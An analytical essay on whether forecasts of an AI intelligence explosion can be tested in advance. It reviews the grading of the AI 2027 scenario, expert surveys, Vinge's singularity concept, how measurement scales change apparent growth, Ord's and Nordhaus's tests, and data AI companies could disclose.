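In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", an almost month-by-month scenario of AI progress. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. "AI 2027" made enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare the pace of real progress with the scenario's.

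Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario was published 21 months before its predicted start of the takeoff in January 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which would delay the start to the end of 2027. The end of the takeoff would move from December 2027 to the middle of 2029.

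The 65 percent is an average over very different measures. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion, while AI's score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind. The average rises to 75 percent if every prediction, rather than every category, gets equal weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because almost half of the predictions were about computing power.

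They graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule mainly because they had decided that it was smaller in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario. The correction is reasonable, but it shows that even the starting point of the most relevant measure was a guess.

Later gradings were higher. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. The scenario had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, according to Todd, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

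In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 after better results on long coding tasks. By August 2026 it was November 2027, about two years earlier than he had forecast eight months before. Lifland was much less certain, giving an 80 percent chance that such AI would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

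A larger surprise followed when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they admitted that less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They calculated that, on this measure, progress was five months ahead of "AI 2027". All of them came to expect that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

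They deserve credit for publishing the failure and changing their minds. But a forecast that moves this much because of one report was not very firm before, and may not be firm now. If METR's estimate was too high, much of the reason for the change would disappear.

### What AI researchers think about an explosion

Grace's group has also asked researchers how likely it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI would do nearly all research and development, which would speed up further progress in AI, and within five years technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast.

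| Answer | Survey published in 2017 | Survey in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely or quite likely | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| About an even chance | 21 percent | 24 percent |
| Unlikely or quite unlikely | 50 percent | 47 percent |

The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which 299 people answered this question. In a sample that size, a three-point difference could easily be chance. Researchers' opinion of the argument hardly changed between the two surveys, even though AI went from mastering Go to passing professional exams in that time.

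In 2023, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. So over the same period they came to expect human-level AI sooner without becoming more confident that it would cause a runaway. They may see these as separate questions, as Thorstad does.

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey also estimated how soon technology would start to improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, assuming human-level AI existed. The median answer was a 20 percent chance within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Most researchers therefore expected such an acceleration eventually but thought a sudden one unlikely.

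*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years after reaching human level, and 75 percent within thirty. The answers in 2023 were similar, at 10 and 60 percent.

These numbers are imprecise. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that every task could be automated by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave even odds for 2116, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey's methods, noting that the invitation hid the exact topic, the group paid participants, and about 15 percent of those it contacted answered. She still says there is little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable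 and treats them as rough estimates.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about its timing and speed. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

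The company researchers know about unreleased systems, but they work for businesses that benefit from high expectations. Neither group was a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are much better evidence of each side's reasoning than of how many people hold each view.

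### From test scores to a takeoff

The people in the 2025 survey who were about right on test scores also expected, at the median, that AI would outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to trust the second forecast because the first was accurate.

Forecasters can often predict next year's test scores by extending the current trend. To forecast a takeoff, they also have to know what happens to the trend once AI does the research, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long experiments take. Two people could agree on every test score until 2027 and still disagree completely about what happens then. Revenue is even weaker evidence about a takeoff than test scores are, because companies could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from AI that never helps to improve itself.

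Likewise, a doubter who was wrong about AI and mathematics is less credible on what machines can do, but may still be right that each round of self-improvement will bring smaller gains than the one before.

Published scorecards leave the predicted takeoff ungraded for the same reason. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum grades the 2024 essay series of that name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In mid-2026 it marked the prediction of AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 as "open" and the prediction of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as "pending". The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* has a separate category for "Not Yet Testable" predictions.

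The AI Futures Project's forecasting error in November was more relevant than any test score because it concerned how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The forecast was too low, which is some evidence that this feedback is stronger than careful modellers expected. But it covered a period when people still directed the research, and a takeoff would begin when they no longer needed to.

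## Why a takeoff forecast is hard to test before the event

Forecasters can soon check a prediction about next year's test scores, but they may not be able to check a takeoff prediction until the takeoff happens, when it could be too late to use the answer. Governments and companies would like earlier evidence, but forecasters don't agree on what would count.

### What "the singularity has begun" could mean

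In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, takes this to mean that people are using AI to write software, do research and improve the next AI systems. If Altman meant that, his statement was already true, and no later event could show it to be false. If he meant that AI was improving itself beyond human control, he was at best premature, because people still set the goals and judged the results. Altman later said that humanity was on the eve of the singularity in December. This contradicts his July statement, but no event in between had refuted it.

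In an October lecture at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok, Jack Clark made the more definite claim that the singularity has begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark's evidence includes AI solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These examples show what AI can do, but they don't measure how fast science is moving.

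However, Clark also forecasts that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years, which people can test. He notes that for half a century, countries have needed more and more researchers to keep finding new ideas. If AI is reversing this trend, progress per human researcher should start to rise in fields such as drug discovery and crop breeding. If that progress were still falling at the old rate in 2032, it would be strong evidence against his forecast. For a fair test, someone would have to set the date, the fields and the size of the speed-up in advance.

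Related terms are defined just as loosely. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Others use it only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which AI has not done. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Nobody could measure that, so they test for a self-sustaining acceleration instead.

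### Hanson's exchange with Vinge

Another reason Vinge's version of the singularity is hard to test is that, by his account, people can't foresee what lies beyond it. To have this idea examined more closely, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public email discussion followed, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

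Vinge claimed that the world after the singularity would be unknowable, and that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. Because people can think abstractly, he argued, they should be able to understand a much more capable mind at least in general terms. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept clever people from thinking about the subject.

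Vinge weakened the claim to a forecast that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. For example, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but its intuition could be extraordinarily good because so much more was happening unconsciously.

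In his next message, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and asked how fast the change would come, but he didn't get a firm answer. By the end of the discussion, he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would follow once superhuman intelligence existed.

Vinge's milder claim, that progress after the singularity would be less understandable, is easier to believe but harder to test than the claim that predictions about that period are impossible. A single successful prediction would refute the stronger claim, but nobody has a scale for how understandable progress is. Both claims concern the world after the singularity, so nobody can check either one beforehand.

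### Growth that changes with the scale

Even people who agree on what to measure can disagree about whether it is accelerating. Chess progress, for example, looks linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning, and neither scale is more correct. The two differ because, as Ord explains, the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength.

Suppose a system's strength is 10 in the first year, then 100, 10,000 and 100 million in the next three. This is faster than exponential growth. The base-10 logarithms of these numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which grow exponentially. The base-2 logarithms of those results are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which grow linearly. The same system's growth can therefore be faster than exponential, exponential or linear, depending on the scale used to measure its strength.

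The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same ambiguity. A rise of 14 points a year looks linear, but by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion it is equivalent to multiplying the computing power used for training by about 8.5 every year.

A true mathematical singularity would appear whichever scale is used, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Ord warns that this holds only if neither scale has an upper limit. A percentage can't go above 100, but a time horizon can grow forever. The table shows what happens if a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work.

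| Chance of a mistake each hour | Success on one-hour tasks | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 6.6 hours |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 69 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 693 hours |
| None | 100 percent | no limit |

METR's time horizon becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes, but that would show only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. Ord points out that it might still lack creativity, need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning as it works. Even a steep rise in the time horizon therefore can't show by itself that a singularity is near. The test also can't measure very long time horizons, because its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours.

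Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained infinities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

### What a limited run of data can show

Even perfect measurements on an agreed scale can't show whether growth will become infinite. Ord's test for a smooth growth equation adds up the time that every future gain in capability would take. If infinitely many gains fit into a finite amount of time, there is a singularity. The result therefore depends on gains that haven't happened yet, which researchers can't measure.

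Suppose two AI systems have each doubled in capability ten times. The first took exactly a year for each doubling, so its growth looks like an ordinary exponential. The second took a year for its first doubling and 10 percent less time for each one after that, so its tenth took under five months. A researcher would expect the second system's capability to explode. But the first system's capability will reach infinity within a year if each doubling from now on takes half as long as the one before, while the second's never will if its doublings stop getting shorter.

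A measure's growth rate can keep rising without the measure ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year, but still finite. Ord's condition that rounds of improvement must shrink towards zero also concerns rounds that haven't happened yet.

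Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for one, and returns below it as some evidence against. This limit matters less in practice because few people need to know whether growth will become infinite. A government wants to know whether AI will be a thousand times more capable in three years, and data on recent doublings are useful for estimating the next few.

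Small errors near the threshold cause a separate problem. The table uses the standard equation from earlier, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a λ of 1, to compare returns to research effort just above and just below 1.

| | r = 1.05 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for three doublings | 13 months | 14 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 39 months | 53 months |
| Time to reach infinity | 11.5 years | never |

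After three doublings, the two cases are only a month apart. To distinguish them that early, researchers would have to measure r far more precisely than any published estimate does. Only the first case leads to a singularity, but the practical difference is smaller than that implies, because by the time the first case reached infinity, software in the second would have become about two million times better. A forecaster who wrongly predicted "no explosion" might therefore still see an enormous change.

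### Why sharing arguments has not brought agreement

When the data are this inconclusive, people rely on what they already believed. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts about the effects of new technology. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent.

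The organisers then tried to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. Participants had to explain their reasoning, could read one another's arguments, and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25 percent, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, so the experts' median was now ten times the superforecasters' rather than five times. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, but their views didn't converge either.

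The essay's author, who is sceptical of explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak evidence. An economic model can produce runaway growth or growth at its usual pace depending on its assumptions, so it gives people little reason to change their minds. They rely instead on starting beliefs that come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it involving AI.

A superforecaster who gives explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance would need evidence 39 times as likely in a world with explosive growth as in one without it to reach even odds. Another theoretical model is unlikely to provide evidence that strong. A measured doubling of economic growth might, but it would arrive after the change had begun.

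### Looking for a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus examines whether better computing could accelerate growth across the whole economy, and proposes looking for early signs of such a change. He thinks the key question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. If it cannot replace workers easily, a shortage of them would still limit output.

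Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The number of workers stays fixed, the technology that makes capital more productive improves by a constant 10 percent a year, and information capital (such as computers and software) can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Capital's share of income then grows slowly, and economic growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, so this kind of singularity doesn't require AI to improve itself.

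In a 2015 paper, Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear in economic data as a singularity approached. The data contradicted four of them, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, he estimated in the version published in 2021 that growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away.

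The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates Nordhaus's tests every month. The lab kept three of his signs and dropped the others.

| Nordhaus's sign | Stanford's treatment, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Dropped, because estimates are hard to keep up to date |
| Productivity growth rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
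| Capital grows faster than output | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital's share rises | Two measures show mild evidence and one shows strong evidence |
| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | Dropped, because regular data are hard to find |

The disagreement over capital and output shows how difficult such tests are. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford researchers think this may happen at first, but that each machine would eventually produce so much that output would grow faster. The same measurement could therefore be evidence for or against a singularity, depending on how far the takeoff had progressed.

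The lab added other measures, such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve. It rates the evidence from six as neutral, four as mild and two as strong, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets, continue upward trends that began long before today's AI. The lab compares recent values with the level in 2010, so a long, slow rise can count as strong evidence. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve measures would probably reach at least the "mild" category by chance. In an earlier version of the tracker, the lab said that its indicators were consistent with a takeoff but did not prove that one was coming.

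Nordhaus's tests could also miss an explosion in AI capabilities. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that such an explosion is already happening but is extremely unlikely to raise economic growth above 10 percent a year within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. If they are right, the tests could show little for years while AI research advanced rapidly. The tests are better suited to the claim that AI will transform the whole economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Growth figures could rule out the ends of that range within a few years.

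### Vinge's signs of failure

Unlike most believers in the singularity, Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. In the 2007 talk, he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to make good use of faster computers. Ever larger software projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting better chips because nobody can make use of them, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends before chips reach their physical limits. People have superb entertainment and vast databases, but no software that can make proper use of the data.

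By late 2026 this had not happened. Large AI models use as much computing power as companies can give them, and demand for AI chips is very strong. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge also suggested that one sign of an approaching singularity would be engineers no longer specifying every step of their most powerful systems and instead using less predictable, biological methods. He said that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might be the best way to describe those systems. Deep learning took off about fourteen years after the exchange, and its neural networks learn their abilities from data.

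Vinge deserves credit for this forecast, but it covers only one way the singularity could fail to happen. Software that makes good use of more chips can still face diminishing returns or slow experiments. Strong demand for chips shows that AI is useful, but it doesn't show that AI can sustain its own acceleration.

Another of Vinge's 1998 signs depends on the choice of scale. He suggested, half seriously, that if there were no singularity, analysts might discover a law that software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Chess programs fit this law if effectiveness is measured in Elo points, but not if it is measured by the odds of winning. Vinge admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

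He also named persistent unemployment caused by technology as a sign, if it was more than people moving between industries. Statisticians can measure such unemployment, but they would need several years of data to tell it from the effects of an ordinary recession.

### What companies could publish or try

The best evidence about a feedback loop in AI research is inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the three things they would most like the companies to disclose:

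- how fast the companies' algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research
- how much AI contributes to research, for example the share of technical advances that it produces

The first alone could reverse their conclusion that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The second would help show how fast research effort has grown, which anyone estimating r needs to know. The third would replace staff's unreliable guesses about their own productivity.

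Companies could publish these figures without describing their methods, but competitors would still learn something about how far ahead a company was. Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. To track the length of each round of improvement, Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report how long they spend on the main phase of training and on the later phase, in which models practise on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

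Even with published records, it would be hard to separate the effect of researchers from that of chips, because companies have usually added both at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore want companies to assign computing power to research teams at random. Under the equal-weight formula for research effort, a team that lost nine-tenths of its chips would keep about 46 percent of its output if σ is 2.58, as in Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic estimate, but only 18 percent if σ is 0.5. With enough teams, a company should be able to detect a difference that large, provided it can find a fair way to score their discoveries.

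A company that cut some research teams' chips to measure the effect on their output would lose some progress during the experiment, which may be why no company has published one. The experiment would also cover only part of the range that matters. Cutting a team's chips by 90 percent leaves ten times as many researchers per chip, while an intelligence explosion might multiply that ratio by thousands. Researchers could extend the range by cutting some teams' chips by 50 percent, others' by 90 percent and a few teams' by 99 percent. If output fell more steeply with each cut than a high σ (meaning researchers can easily substitute for chips) predicts, that would be a good reason to expect a chip shortage to slow a takeoff.
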